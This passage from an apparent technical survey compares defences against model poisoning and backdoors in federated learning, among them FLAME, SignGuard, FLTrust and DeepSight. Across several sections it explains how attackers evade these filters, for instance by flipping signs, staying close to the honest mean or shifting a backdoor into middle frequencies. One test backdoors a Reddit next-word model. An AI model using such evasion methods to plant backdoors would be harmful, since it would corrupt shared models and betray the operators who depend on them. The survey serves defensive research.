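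FLAME's algorithm measures angles between the clients' whole models, though Nguyen and colleagues describe them as angles between updates. This makes the clustering step partly sensitive to the length of an update, because a client's model is the sum of the global model and the client's update, and enlarging the update changes the direction of that sum. For example, if the global model is (0, 10), an update of (1, 0) turns it by 6°, and one of (6, 0) turns it by 31°.

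The server sets the length limit to the median length of all updates, including those it has rejected, so the limit stays reliable even if the clustering step has removed many honest clients. The limit also falls as updates become shorter during training.

The Gaussian noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of $\lambda$ times the median update length. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images and text and to 0.01 for network traffic. Even these small values can produce substantial noise in total because every parameter receives some. For their image model, which has about 2.7 million parameters, the full noise vector is about 1.6 times as long as the median update.

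Nguyen and colleagues justify the noise with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a single training example can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. They argue that a model with enough differential privacy cannot contain a backdoor, and they support this with a formal proof for linear models and experiments on neural networks. However, their values of $\varepsilon$ range from 395 to 4,191. A factor of $e^{395}$ is too large to rule anything out, so the case for the noise depends on the experiments.

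### How well FLAME works, and which part does the work

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, intrusion detection in traffic from smart-home devices, and image classification on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The main attack was a backdoor from Bagdasaryan and colleagues that limits how much each malicious model differs from the honest ones.

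The study defines its true positive and true negative rates unusually. The true positive rate is the share of removed models that were malicious, and the true negative rate is the share of accepted models that were honest. The table labels them by these definitions.

| Task | Removed models that were malicious | Accepted models that were honest | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLAME | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FLAME under attack |
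|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 0% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |

The backdoor failed in all three tasks and accuracy hardly changed, but the filter made many mistakes. On Reddit, it removed 3.5 honest models for every malicious one, and on CIFAR-10, about one in seven of the models it accepted was malicious. It did much better in another test on device traffic, where 40 of 100 clients were malicious and planted up to eight backdoors. The reported rates of 95.2% and 100% mean that it removed all 40 attackers and only two of the 60 honest clients.

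FLAME also limited three other backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 to success rates between 0.5% and 4.0%. When all the clients were honest, training with FLAME took 1.67 extra rounds on average to come within 1% of its usual accuracy. Once malicious clients outnumbered honest ones, the clustering step selected the malicious majority and the defence failed.

Poisoned updates that stay close to the majority are harder to find. Suppose each honest update consists of a part that all clients share and an individual part that is three times as long and at right angles to it. In a large round, an honest update's cosine similarity to the honest mean is about 0.32. A malicious update made of the shared part and an equally long harmful shift at right angles to it has a similarity of 0.71, so it looks more typical than the honest updates. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious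 Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved a related result, that malicious updates from the attack in *A Little Is Enough* can be closer to the honest mean than some honest updates are, by both distance and angle.

Nguyen and colleagues concede that clustering cannot find every poisoned model, because attackers control both the direction and the length of what they send. They designed the clustering step to remove only the models that would do the most damage, and rely on clipping and noise to deal with the rest. In one of their tests, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and their models filled the gap between the honest group and the most heavily poisoned models. Clustering alone removed only honest models, which raised the attackers' share of the average from 40% to about 67%, and the backdoor always worked. Adding clipping and noise reduced the attack success rate to zero,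 even though clustering still missed nearly all of the attackers.

Noise cannot replace the other steps. In a test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that accuracy fell to 54%. After clustering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 81%. Adding clipping brought accuracy back to 100%. The filter is useful even when it misidentifies many clients, because it reduces how much noise the server needs.

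Nguyen and colleagues presented FLAME at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022. Later that year, *More is Better (Mostly)*, a paper on backdoors in federated graph neural networks, reported that its attacks could bypass FLAME. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues replied that the other team had implemented only the clustering step, leaving out clipping and noise. They say the team accepted this and corrected its statement. The reply is a fair defence of FLAME as a complete system, but it doesn't change how well the clustering step identifies attackers, and an operator cannot rely on that step alone to decide which clients to investigate or ban.

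### Counting signs with SignGuard

SignGuard, a filter by Xu, Huang and colleagues, uses the signs of an update's entries. The small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* stay within the ordinary variation between honest clients, but they can still turn positive values negative because the average honest value of a parameter is often smaller than that variation. The shifted update can then contain an unusual number of negative entries.

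For each update, the server takes a random 10% of the parameters and calculates what shares of the entries are positive, negative and zero. It groups the updates by these three shares and keeps the largest group. A separate test removes updates shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times the median. The server averages the updates that pass both tests, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

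Xu, Huang and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and IID data. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the model's best accuracy during training was 93% with SignGuard and 43% with Multi-Krum. Under the Min-Max attack, it was 93% with SignGuard and 21% with Multi-Krum. SignGuard let through no malicious updates under either attack and wrongly removed 3% to 5% of the honest ones.

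The shares of positive and negative entries in an update do not show which entries are positive. If the two shares are equal, reversing every sign leaves them unchanged. The CIFAR-10 model had nearly balanced signs, and when attackers reversed their updates, SignGuard accepted 39% of the malicious updates and removed 31% of the honest ones. A version that also uses cosine similarity accepted 10% of the malicious updates, and accuracy rose from 89% to 92%.

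That version removed more than a fifth of the honest updates under every attack for which Xu, Huang and colleagues report the figure. With IID data this does little harm, since the remaining clients have the same kinds of examples. With non-IID data, some of the discarded clients may hold examples that no other client has. SignGuard achieved good accuracy in the non-IID tests, but Xu, Huang and colleagues do not report how many honest clients it removed in those tests. They also leave attackers who know about the filter to future work.

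### Direction and signs together in AlignIns

Xu, Zhang and Hu designed AlignIns (CVPR 2025) mainly to detect backdoors. It gives each update two scores. The first is the update's cosine similarity to the current global model. The second measures how well the update's signs agree with those of the other clients. To compute it, the server finds the majority sign for each parameter, takes the 30% of the update's entries with the largest absolute values, and counts how many have the majority sign. It leaves out smaller entries because their signs are unstable and could obscure a pattern in the important ones.

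The server subtracts the median from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It removes an update if either result is above 1 or below −1, so it rejects updates that agree too much as well as those that agree too little. Two attacks designed to evade AlignIns, one by copying an honest client's signs and the other by copying the majority's, succeeded on only about 2% of the chosen CIFAR-10 inputs. The server detected the second attack because the malicious updates agreed perfectly with the majority's signs.

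These limits are so strict that if the two scores were independent and each followed a bell curve, about 53% of clients would fail at least one test in a round with no attack. With no attack and non-IID data, AlignIns reduced accuracy from 85% to 84% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 59% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

In exchange, AlignIns stopped nearly all the backdoors. Xu, Zhang and Hu used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the attacks' success rate against AlignIns, averaged over three attacks, was 1.8%, the same as for a hypothetical filter that removes exactly the malicious clients. It was 50% against Multi-Krum and 43% against FoolsGold. They did not include FLAME in the comparison. Under an untargeted attack with the same data split, AlignIns and SignGuard both had an accuracy of 85%.

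The good results again depend on shortening long updates as well as filtering. With IID data, either score alone kept a simple backdoor's success rate below 4%. With non-IID data, the backdoor succeeded on 94% of the chosen inputs when AlignIns used only the sign score, 78% when it used only the cosine score and 47% when it used both. The rate fell to 1.7% when the server used both scores and also shortened long updates to the median length.

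The choice of cutoffs matters just as much. Doubling both cutoffs raised the simple backdoor's success rate from 1.7% to 57%. Stricter cutoffs could also help the attacker. Under an attack that keeps malicious models close to the global model, halving only the cosine cutoff raised the success rate from 2% to 64%. On CIFAR-100, however, the success rate stayed below 1% at every setting tested.

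## Scores on selected layers or compressed updates

A poisoned change may affect only a small part of a model, so ordinary differences between clients can hide it in a score computed over every parameter. Suppose a model has 1.7 million parameters and honest updates typically differ from their mean by $\sigma$ in each one. An attacker adds a harmful shift of length $200\sigma$ to a single layer of 10,000 parameters. The shift increases the update's distance from the mean by about 1% over the whole model, but more than doubles it within that layer. A server can therefore detect more by scoring selected layers or a short summary of each update, but only if it selects the right part, because changes elsewhere do not affect the score.

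### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a filter called Divide-and-Conquer in response to their own Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. They reason that malicious updates do serious harm only if they differ markedly from honest ones in some direction, which also makes the updates vary more along that direction. In each round, the server

1. picks a random set of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, and ignores the rest;
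2. subtracts the mean $\mu$ from each shortened update $\tilde\Delta_i$;
3. finds the direction $v$, a vector of length one, along which the centred updates vary most;
4. scores each client by its squared projection on that direction, $s_i = \big((\tilde\Delta_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$;
5. removes the highest-scoring clients, usually as many as the number of attackers it expects.

The server can repeat these steps with new random sets and keep only the clients that pass every time, though one round was enough in the experiments. It then averages the full updates of the remaining clients. Because the score uses only one direction, small differences in thousands of other directions do not add up to hide the attack.

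The seven-client round has only two parameters, so the server can use both. The table gives the scores for all seven clients and those after the server removes F and recomputes the mean and the direction.

| Client | Score, all seven clients | Score after removing F |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| B, honest | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| C, honest | 1.54 | 0.13 |
| D, honest | 1.31 | 0.00 |
| E, honest, unusual data | 0.12 | 1.12 |
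| F, malicious, crude | 34.31 | – |
| G, malicious, careful | 0.88 | 0.12 |

F has by far the highest score at first. E has the lowest, because F pulls the mean towards E. If the server expects two attackers, the published method removes F and C together. C is honest, but A, B and D sent similar updates, so the model loses little. The average of the remaining updates is (0.78, 0.20), only 0.07 from the honest mean.

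Removing one client at a time gives a worse result. Once F is gone, the direction of greatest variation runs towards E, so a second pass removes E and keeps G. The five remaining updates are the same ones Multi-Krum keeps, and their average is 0.29 away from the honest mean.

Filters that recentre after each removal therefore need a stopping rule. The filter in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) keeps removing updates as long as the variance exceeds a threshold in at least $p$ of the main directions. In the example, removing F reduces the largest variance from 5.8 to 0.24, so with $p=1$ and a threshold of 1, the filter would stop with E and G still included. To set such a threshold, the server needs to know how much honest clients' updates normally differ.

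### What spectral filtering guarantees

These scores are called spectral because they use the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the variances along its main directions. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) used a spectral score to find poisoned examples in an ordinary training set, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr adapted its analysis to client updates.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the malicious share of the updates, and suppose that neither the honest nor the malicious updates have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the honest mean $\mu_B$ and the malicious mean $\mu_M$ satisfy

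$$\lVert \mu_B-\mu_M\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cutoff along $v$ separates the two groups, with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each on the wrong side. When 20% of the updates are malicious, the means must be at least $5.5\sigma$ apart. Attackers who stay closer than that can evade the filter, but they can move the plain average by only $\varepsilon\lVert\mu_B-\mu_M\rVert < \sqrt{6\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, or $1.1\sigma$.

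This limit does not grow with the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the coordinate-wise median, whose worst-case error under the same kind of assumption grows with $\sqrt d$, a factor of 100 for 10,000 parameters. The paper's bounds for spectral filters still include a sampling error, which grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as more clients take part. The bounds assume IID data and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have.

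If the server scores only a sample of the parameters, the guarantee covers only that part of the update. A sample of 10,000 from 1.7 million contains 0.6% of the parameters. If a malicious shift is spread evenly over the model and honest noise is independent in each parameter, meeting the condition in the sample requires the two means to be about 13 times as far apart in the full model as they would need to be if the server checked every parameter. If the shift is confined to 100 parameters, there is a 55% chance that the sample contains none of them. But the attacker cannot know in advance which parameters the server will examine.

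Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced sampling mainly to reduce computation, which they estimate at order $d^3$ for a full update. That estimate assumes the server works with a complete covariance matrix. With 100 clients, a server can find the same direction from a 100-by-100 table of products between updates, which takes roughly as much computation as Krum, so sampling may be less necessary than they suggest.

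Divide-and-Conquer did well on IID data. When 20% of clients were malicious and knew all the honest updates, the strongest attack reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from 67.6% to 61.5%. With the best earlier defence, accuracy on the same task fell by up to 36.8 percentage points. When the Divide-and-Conquer filter accepted many malicious updates, most were too close to the honest mean to do much harm.

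On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, the protection depended on what the attacker knew. A Min-Sum attacker with access to the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Without that access, no attack brought it below 73.9%, which was better than the 66.4% of the best earlier defence. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the failure to the honest updates not sharing a common direction. The greatest variation in a round may then come from differences among honest clients, in which case removing the clients with the highest scores removes honest ones.

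An informed attacker can also keep its changes within the directions in which honest updates normally vary. *SpectralKrum* (2025) tested such an attack and concluded that fitting the usual pattern of variation is not enough to show that an update is honest. Its filter learns the usual directions from past averages, which attackers can influence less than they can the current round's updates. However, the filter adapts slowly when honest clients' data change.

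### The last layer in CosDefense

The last layer of a classifier turns internal features into a score for each class, so it depends heavily on the labels in a client's data. In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (2023), Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr trained ten digit-recognition models separately on non-IID data and found that the models differed most in their last layers. Their filter, CosDefense, scores only the last layer.

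The server scores each client by the absolute cosine similarity between the last layer of the global model and the client's update to that layer, then removes every client whose score is above the mean. A high score is suspect because honest updates tended to become less aligned with the global weights as training progressed, while the average similarity rose sharply when an attack began.

In the main test, 30% of 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. The attackers used inner product manipulation, which is meant to make the average point away from the true gradient. CosDefense ended with 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 52% on CIFAR-10. Krum fell to about 10% on both, and a coordinate-wise median with a length limit reached about 20%. The comparison puts Krum at a disadvantage, because about a third of draws contain four or more attackers and Krum can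 withstand only three among ten clients.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested CosDefense only against this attack, so they did not show that it can handle other kinds of poisoning. Unless all scores are equal, its cutoff removes at least one client in every round, even when every client is honest. The choice of layer adds to the risk of removal for honest clients with unusual labels, because their updates are likely to differ most in the layer that the server scores.

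### Choosing layers anew in each round with FedSurrogate

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) uses the updates the server receives to choose which layers to examine. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between every pair of clients' updates, then divides the result by the median across layers. A value of 1.5 means that clients' updates differ 50% more in that layer than in the median layer. The server selects the five layers with the highest values, where the researchers expect the backdoor to be. It then looks for a majority cluster in those layers, much as FLAME does for whole models.

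Clients outside the cluster are only suspects at this point. A second score, based on a fixed set of later layers and averaged over rounds, is meant to readmit honest suspects and identify attackers inside the cluster. The published description is inconsistent because it treats a high score as a sign of honesty, but its formulas readmit suspects with low scores and remove accepted clients with high ones.

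If a client remains a suspect, the server replaces its five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the suspect's other layers and gives the resulting model a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for trusted clients and 0.7 for restored ones. An honest client flagged by mistake can therefore still contribute, but so can an attacker if part of the backdoor lies outside the five layers.

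Abacha and colleagues used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table shows the range of false positive rates across three backdoor attacks.

| Data | FedSurrogate | FLAME | AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.1–1.2% | 31.9–32.0% | 27.8–49.2% |
| Clothing images | 1.1–1.2% | 31.4–31.5% | 56.2–58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2–9.1% | 31.9% | 40.3–42.2% |
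| CIFAR-100 | 2.3–7.9% | 31.9% | 6.2–28.9% |

Accuracy was higher when fewer honest clients were flagged. On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate and FLAME both kept the average attack success rate at 1.8%, but accuracy was 87.7% with FedSurrogate and 83.3% with FLAME, compared with 90.1% for undefended training. When Abacha and colleagues added FedSurrogate's components one at a time, restoring honest clients that had been suspected brought the largest gain in accuracy, 1.6 percentage points.

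An attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor raised FedSurrogate's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. The attack succeeded on only 1.1% of the chosen inputs, but accuracy fell to 84.7%. Two attacks designed with full knowledge of FedSurrogate reduced accuracy less and also had low success rates.

Larger groups of attackers did defeat the filter. The attack's success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to seven attackers among the 20 clients, then rose to 15% with eight and 75% with nine. The majority rule probably contributes to this jump because a cluster must contain at least 11 clients. With nine attackers, only 11 honest clients remain, so one honest client with unusual data can prevent the server from finding an all-honest cluster.

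### Reconstruction error

A server can also learn what normal training looks like before the federation starts. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) does this with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. The server uses public data to train a model of the same type as the federation's, saves the weights after each step and trains the autoencoder on a random sample of those weights. The autoencoder reduces each sample to 100 numbers.

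During federated training, the server passes the same kind of sample from each client through the autoencoder. The outlier score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the output. This error should be small for patterns similar to the autoencoder's training data and large for others. As in CosDefense, the server removes every client whose score is above the mean.

Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a filter flags every malicious client and no honest ones. The score was at least 0.97 for added noise and reversed updates on all three data sets. For backdoors, it ranged from 0.87 on FEMNIST to 1.00 on handwritten digits. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a filter would score 0.87 if, for example, it caught all 30 but flagged nine honest clients.

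The autoencoder supplies an outside standard of normality, so the method does not need honest clients to outnumber attackers. It worked in tests where half the clients in a round were malicious. But the standard in those tests was unusually good, because Li and colleagues trained the autoencoder on models fitted to the test portions of the same data sets that the federation used. A real server may have no public data that match its clients' data so closely, and honest updates could then look abnormal too.

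They also argue that attackers cannot plan around the cutoff, because the server calculates it only after all the updates arrive. But an attacker does not need to know the cutoff if its update reconstructs as well as an honest one. They further argue that such a small change would do little damage, but this relies on an analysis of linear regression and does not rule out a subtle backdoor in a neural network.

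### Low frequencies in FreqFed

*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) summarises each client's model with the discrete cosine transform, which is widely used to compress images. The transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the table, and high frequencies describe abrupt ones. The server transforms each client's weights and keeps only the low-frequency coefficients. It then clusters the clients by the cosine distance between their coefficients and averages the models in the largest cluster.

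For a square table, the rule keeps about one coefficient in eight. With the usual scaling, the transform preserves all distances and angles, so any advantage over clustering the original weights must come from discarding the rest. Fereidooni and colleagues expect poisoning to show up in the coefficients they keep because neural networks learn low frequencies first and because most of the energy in model weights (the sum of their squares) lies at low frequencies. They report that FreqFed stopped untargeted attacks and backdoors in tests on images, text, network traffic and speech, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

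Other researchers have adopted the idea. *ZORRO* (2025) uses a nearly identical selection because the transform packs most of the information into a few coefficients. It works in split learning, where the client and the server each train part of a network. *ProtegoFed* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors tend towards low frequencies, which networks learn quickly.

However, that evidence concerns how a network's output varies with its input, not how its weights vary across a table. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. Reordering them together with their connections does not change the model's behaviour, but it moves the energy in the weights to other frequencies. Clients can still be compared because they all start from the same global model, but it is less clear why a backdoor should appear at low frequencies.

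An attacker may also be able to evade FreqFed by moving the backdoor's signal to other frequencies. *TASER* (2026), a defence for drone swarms that train without a central server, describes attacks that imitate honest updates at low frequencies and suppress anomalies at high ones. This pushes the backdoor into the middle frequencies, most of which FreqFed ignores.

### Many features at once in FedMAST

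Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) observe in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* that an attacker who suppresses one sign of poisoning may produce another. Their filter, FedMAST, therefore computes 22 structural features of each update, including its length and direction, how its length is divided among the layers, the shape of the distribution of its entries, and how well individual layers agree with other clients' updates. The server takes each feature's difference from the round's median and divides it by a robust measure of spread.

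It combines the results into three main scores:

- The round score finds the group of related features in which the client looks most unusual.
- The pair score combines features that an attacker should find hard to disguise together, such as the update's direction and the structure of its last layer.
- The historical score compares the client with updates that the server accepted earlier.

The server normally rejects a client if at least two of these scores exceed their cutoffs. The pair score for normalised features $z_a$ and $z_b$ is $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$. It rises whenever either feature is extreme, whether or not the relationship between them is unusual.

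FedMAST runs a separate test on six spectral features, two for each of three later blocks in the network. One measures how strongly the block's update is concentrated in a single pattern, and the other measures how evenly it is spread over many. The test checks whether a client's values drift in a consistent direction over the rounds it takes part in, so clients need stable identities.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, drawing ten of 100 clients per round. The average attack success rate was between 0.9% and 2.6%, and FedMAST accepted at most 7.7% of the malicious updates. No single type of evidence was enough against all the attacks. When attackers aligned each layer of their updates with honest ones, each of the three main scores flagged less than 2% of the malicious updates, while the spectral test flagged 89%. Against 3DFed, an attack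 that uses decoy models, the main scores flagged every malicious update and the spectral test flagged none.

The filter is only partly responsible for the low success rates. Whenever a round looks suspicious, FedMAST also replaces the mean of the accepted updates with their coordinate-wise median, which happened in 98% of rounds under the layer-alignment attack. The server also began the main tests with records from 50 rounds without an attack. In a test without such records, the server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the backdoor worked on about 20% of the chosen inputs. The server rejected every malicious update after that.

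FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest clients' updates, depending on the attack, and it repeatedly rejected the same clients. Over the six tests, five clients accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, although they supplied only 6.5% of the honest updates. The server rejected 69% of their updates. In a further test with more uneven data, the five clients it rejected most often had label mixes similar to those of other clients, so unusual labels alone do not explain why FedMAST rejected them so often.

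Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack to evade FedMAST's structural features, but the filter rejected all of the attack's updates. They did not test attackers who optimise against the spectral records or who return under new identities.

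## Scores from testing the submitted model

The server can also add a client's update to the global model and test the result. The model's behavior might distinguish an honest client with unusual data from an attacker whose update looks similar. A server with its own trustworthy data may not need most clients to be honest. But the server has to find test inputs without using the clients' data, and the quality of those inputs limits the quality of the scores.

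### Loss and error on the server's data

The most direct test uses labelled examples that the server has collected. For each client, the server averages the round's updates with and without that client's update, then compares the two resulting models by their error rate or loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) on those examples. It rejects the updates that make the model worse.

Suppose that in the seven-client round, the loss on the server's examples is the squared distance between the model's step and (1, 0). With all seven updates, the loss is 1.32. Leaving out F, the crude attacker, reduces it to 0.05, while leaving out any other client increases it, so only F fails. If the server repeats the test without F, the only client that raises the loss is E, the honest one with unusual data, because the server has no examples that E's update would improve. Leaving out G, the careful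 attacker, would increase the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, so the server keeps G.

Error rates are a coarser measure. With 100 examples, they change in steps of one percentage point, and one client's influence on the average is often too small to change any prediction. A backdoor that leaves the answers on ordinary examples unchanged affects neither measure. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that an earlier method that used server data to remove updates was ineffective in many cases.

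### FLTrust

Cao and colleagues instead use the server's data to produce an update for comparison. The server needs a small, clean data set, 100 examples by default, which its employees could collect and label. In each round, the server

1. trains the global model on its own data, as a client would, to obtain a server update $\Delta_0$;
2. computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between each client's update and $\Delta_0$, and replaces negative values with zero to get a trust score;
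3. rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$;
4. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The resulting step is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)}\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

The rescaling shortens long updates. It also lengthens short ones, because Cao and colleagues expect most short updates to come from honest clients. The average excludes the server's own update.

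Every update with a positive weight points at least partly in the server's direction, so their average does too. However many clients are malicious, they cannot reverse the server's step or make the average longer than $\Delta_0$, but they can still push the average sideways. An update at 45° to the server's has a trust score of 0.71, and a backdoored client that also trains on ordinary data may well stay within that angle.

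In the seven-client round, a server update of (1, 0) produces a step of about (0.95, 0.01). F gets no weight, but E gets only 4% and G gets 18%. This step is 0.25 from the honest mean of (0.84, 0.24), mainly because E has almost no influence. The table compares these weights with those for two other server updates.

| Client | Server update (1.0, 0.0) | Server update (0.84, 0.24) | Server update (1.0, −0.3) |
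|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| B, honest | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| C, honest | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| D, honest | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| E, honest, unusual data | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| F, malicious, crude | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| G, malicious, careful | 18% | 16% | 21% |

The middle column shows what would happen if the server's data perfectly represented the honest clients. Even then, E would get less than half of its fair share of 20%. If the server's data contain no cases like E's, the server update may point in the direction shown in the last column, which excludes E and gives G the highest trust score. The finished model would then do badly on cases like E's, and the server could not discover this from its own data.

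### How much FLTrust depends on the server's data

FLTrust did well when the server's data were representative. In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the data were moderately uneven across clients. FLTrust's error rate was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under attack, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. One of the attacks was optimised against FLTrust by an attacker who could see every honest update. A backdoor worked on all the chosen inputs under plain averaging but on 2% of them under FLTrust.

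The model still learned mostly from the clients. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues changed FLTrust to keep negative trust scores, the error on digits rose to 28% without any attack. When they included the server's own update in the average with a trust score of 1, the optimised attack raised the error to 94%.

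FLTrust also provably keeps the global model within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious, if the loss is strongly convex and the server and client data come from the same distribution. The bound grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of server examples. This factor is about 130 for 1.7 million parameters and 100 examples, so the guarantee is weak for a large network.

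Cao and colleagues tested the effect of unrepresentative data by drawing a growing share of the server's examples from a single class. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%.

| Share of server examples from one class | Error, no attack | Error, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

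At 60%, accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, but an attacker could already ruin the model. An operator who looked only at accuracy without an attack would miss this. At 80%, the server's data prevented the model from learning at all.

More server data do not help if the clients' data differ too much. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave FLTrust 500 images in a test on CIFAR-100 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Accuracy was 27%, about half that of plain averaging, and six backdoor attacks succeeded on an average of 93% of the chosen inputs. This test was harder than any of the image tests by Cao and colleagues because it had more classes (100) and divided the data among clients more unevenly.

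### Random inputs and the output layer in DeepSight

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, look for traces that a client's training data leave in its update, without using any server data. They reason that an attacker who wants a strong backdoor has to train on many examples with the target label. In their word-prediction example, the backdoor makes a model complete "pasta from astoria tastes" with "delicious". If half of the client's training data is for this backdoor, five words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 account for half of its labels.

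In a classifier's output layer, each neuron corresponds to one label, and training changes the neurons of frequent labels most. For each output neuron, DeepSight adds up the absolute changes in its weights and bias, squares the total, and divides the result by the sum of these squares over all output neurons. These normalised energies roughly show the client's mix of labels, and they don't change if an attacker scales up the whole update.

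The server then counts the neurons whose energy exceeds 1% of the client's highest energy, or a higher percentage if there are fewer than 100 classes. A low count means a few labels dominate. DeepSight marks a client as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count.

An honest client may also have only a few labels, so DeepSight does not reject clients on this basis alone. It groups clients that seem to have similar data, using three kinds of evidence:

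- the normalised energies;
- the cosine distances between the clients' changes to the output-layer biases;
- the models' responses to random inputs.

For the last of these, the server feeds 20,000 random inputs to each client's model and to the global model. For each label, it divides the client model's probability by the global model's and averages the ratios over the inputs. It repeats this with two more sets of random inputs. The inputs can be random because heavy training on one label tends to raise that label's probability for every input.

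It clusters the clients separately by each kind of evidence and then combines the results. If at least a third of the clients in a final cluster are suspicious, the server rejects the whole cluster. Otherwise it accepts all of them, including the suspicious ones. It then shortens long updates to the median length. An honest client with few labels risks rejection if its cluster consists of clients like itself, but is safe if the cluster includes enough clients with more varied data.

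In the main tests, on Reddit posts and smart-home traffic, DeepSight removed every malicious model and no honest ones. The backdoor failed and accuracy did not fall. These attackers devoted a large share of their data to the backdoor, which is the case DeepSight is designed to detect. When only 5% of a malicious client's examples were poisoned, the filter detected none of the malicious models. It missed six out of 25 at both 8% and 10%. The backdoor still failed in these tests because shortening the updates suppressed it.

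Another experiment tested the two parts of the defence separately. The attackers tried to make an intrusion detector accept traffic from one or more phases of Mirai, a malicious program that takes over household devices. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over nine types of device.

| Phases in the backdoor | No defence | Shortening only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
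| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

The filter stopped the simplest backdoor but did almost nothing against the most complex one, whose training data were varied enough to look ordinary. Complex backdoors require larger changes to the model, so the length limit weakens them more. Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who left the output layer unchanged to evade the energy score, but then even the attackers' own models failed to learn the backdoor.

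The energy score reduces clients' privacy because it works by estimating which labels are common in each client's data. A server that runs DeepSight therefore learns something about its honest clients' data.

### Noise in FedNIA and synthetic examples in SafeFL

Like DeepSight, *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses random inputs, but it examines every layer rather than mainly the output layer. In each round, the server feeds 100 noise inputs to the global model and each client's model, records the activations (the values the neurons produce) and averages them over the inputs. As in the filter by Li and colleagues, the outlier score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but here the server trains the autoencoder on the global model's average activations and applies it to each client's. The server removes clients whose error exceeds the mean by more than a chosen multiple of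 the standard deviation.

Hallaji and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten characters and clothing images with 50 clients, of which 2% to 20% were malicious. The attackers altered images, changed labels or planted backdoors. FedNIA had the best overall accuracy of the methods tested. Without an attack, it started more slowly than plain averaging on the characters but eventually matched it. But the test was mild. The paper calls its data non-IID, but each client received an equally large random sample from the same data set, so the clients' data were close to IID. The attackers poisoned only their training data and did not know how the server combined the updates, so the results do not show whether FedNIA can withstand an attacker who imitates normal activations.

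Averaging also discards information. If a backdoor changes the activations for one noise input in 100, the average changes by only a hundredth as much.

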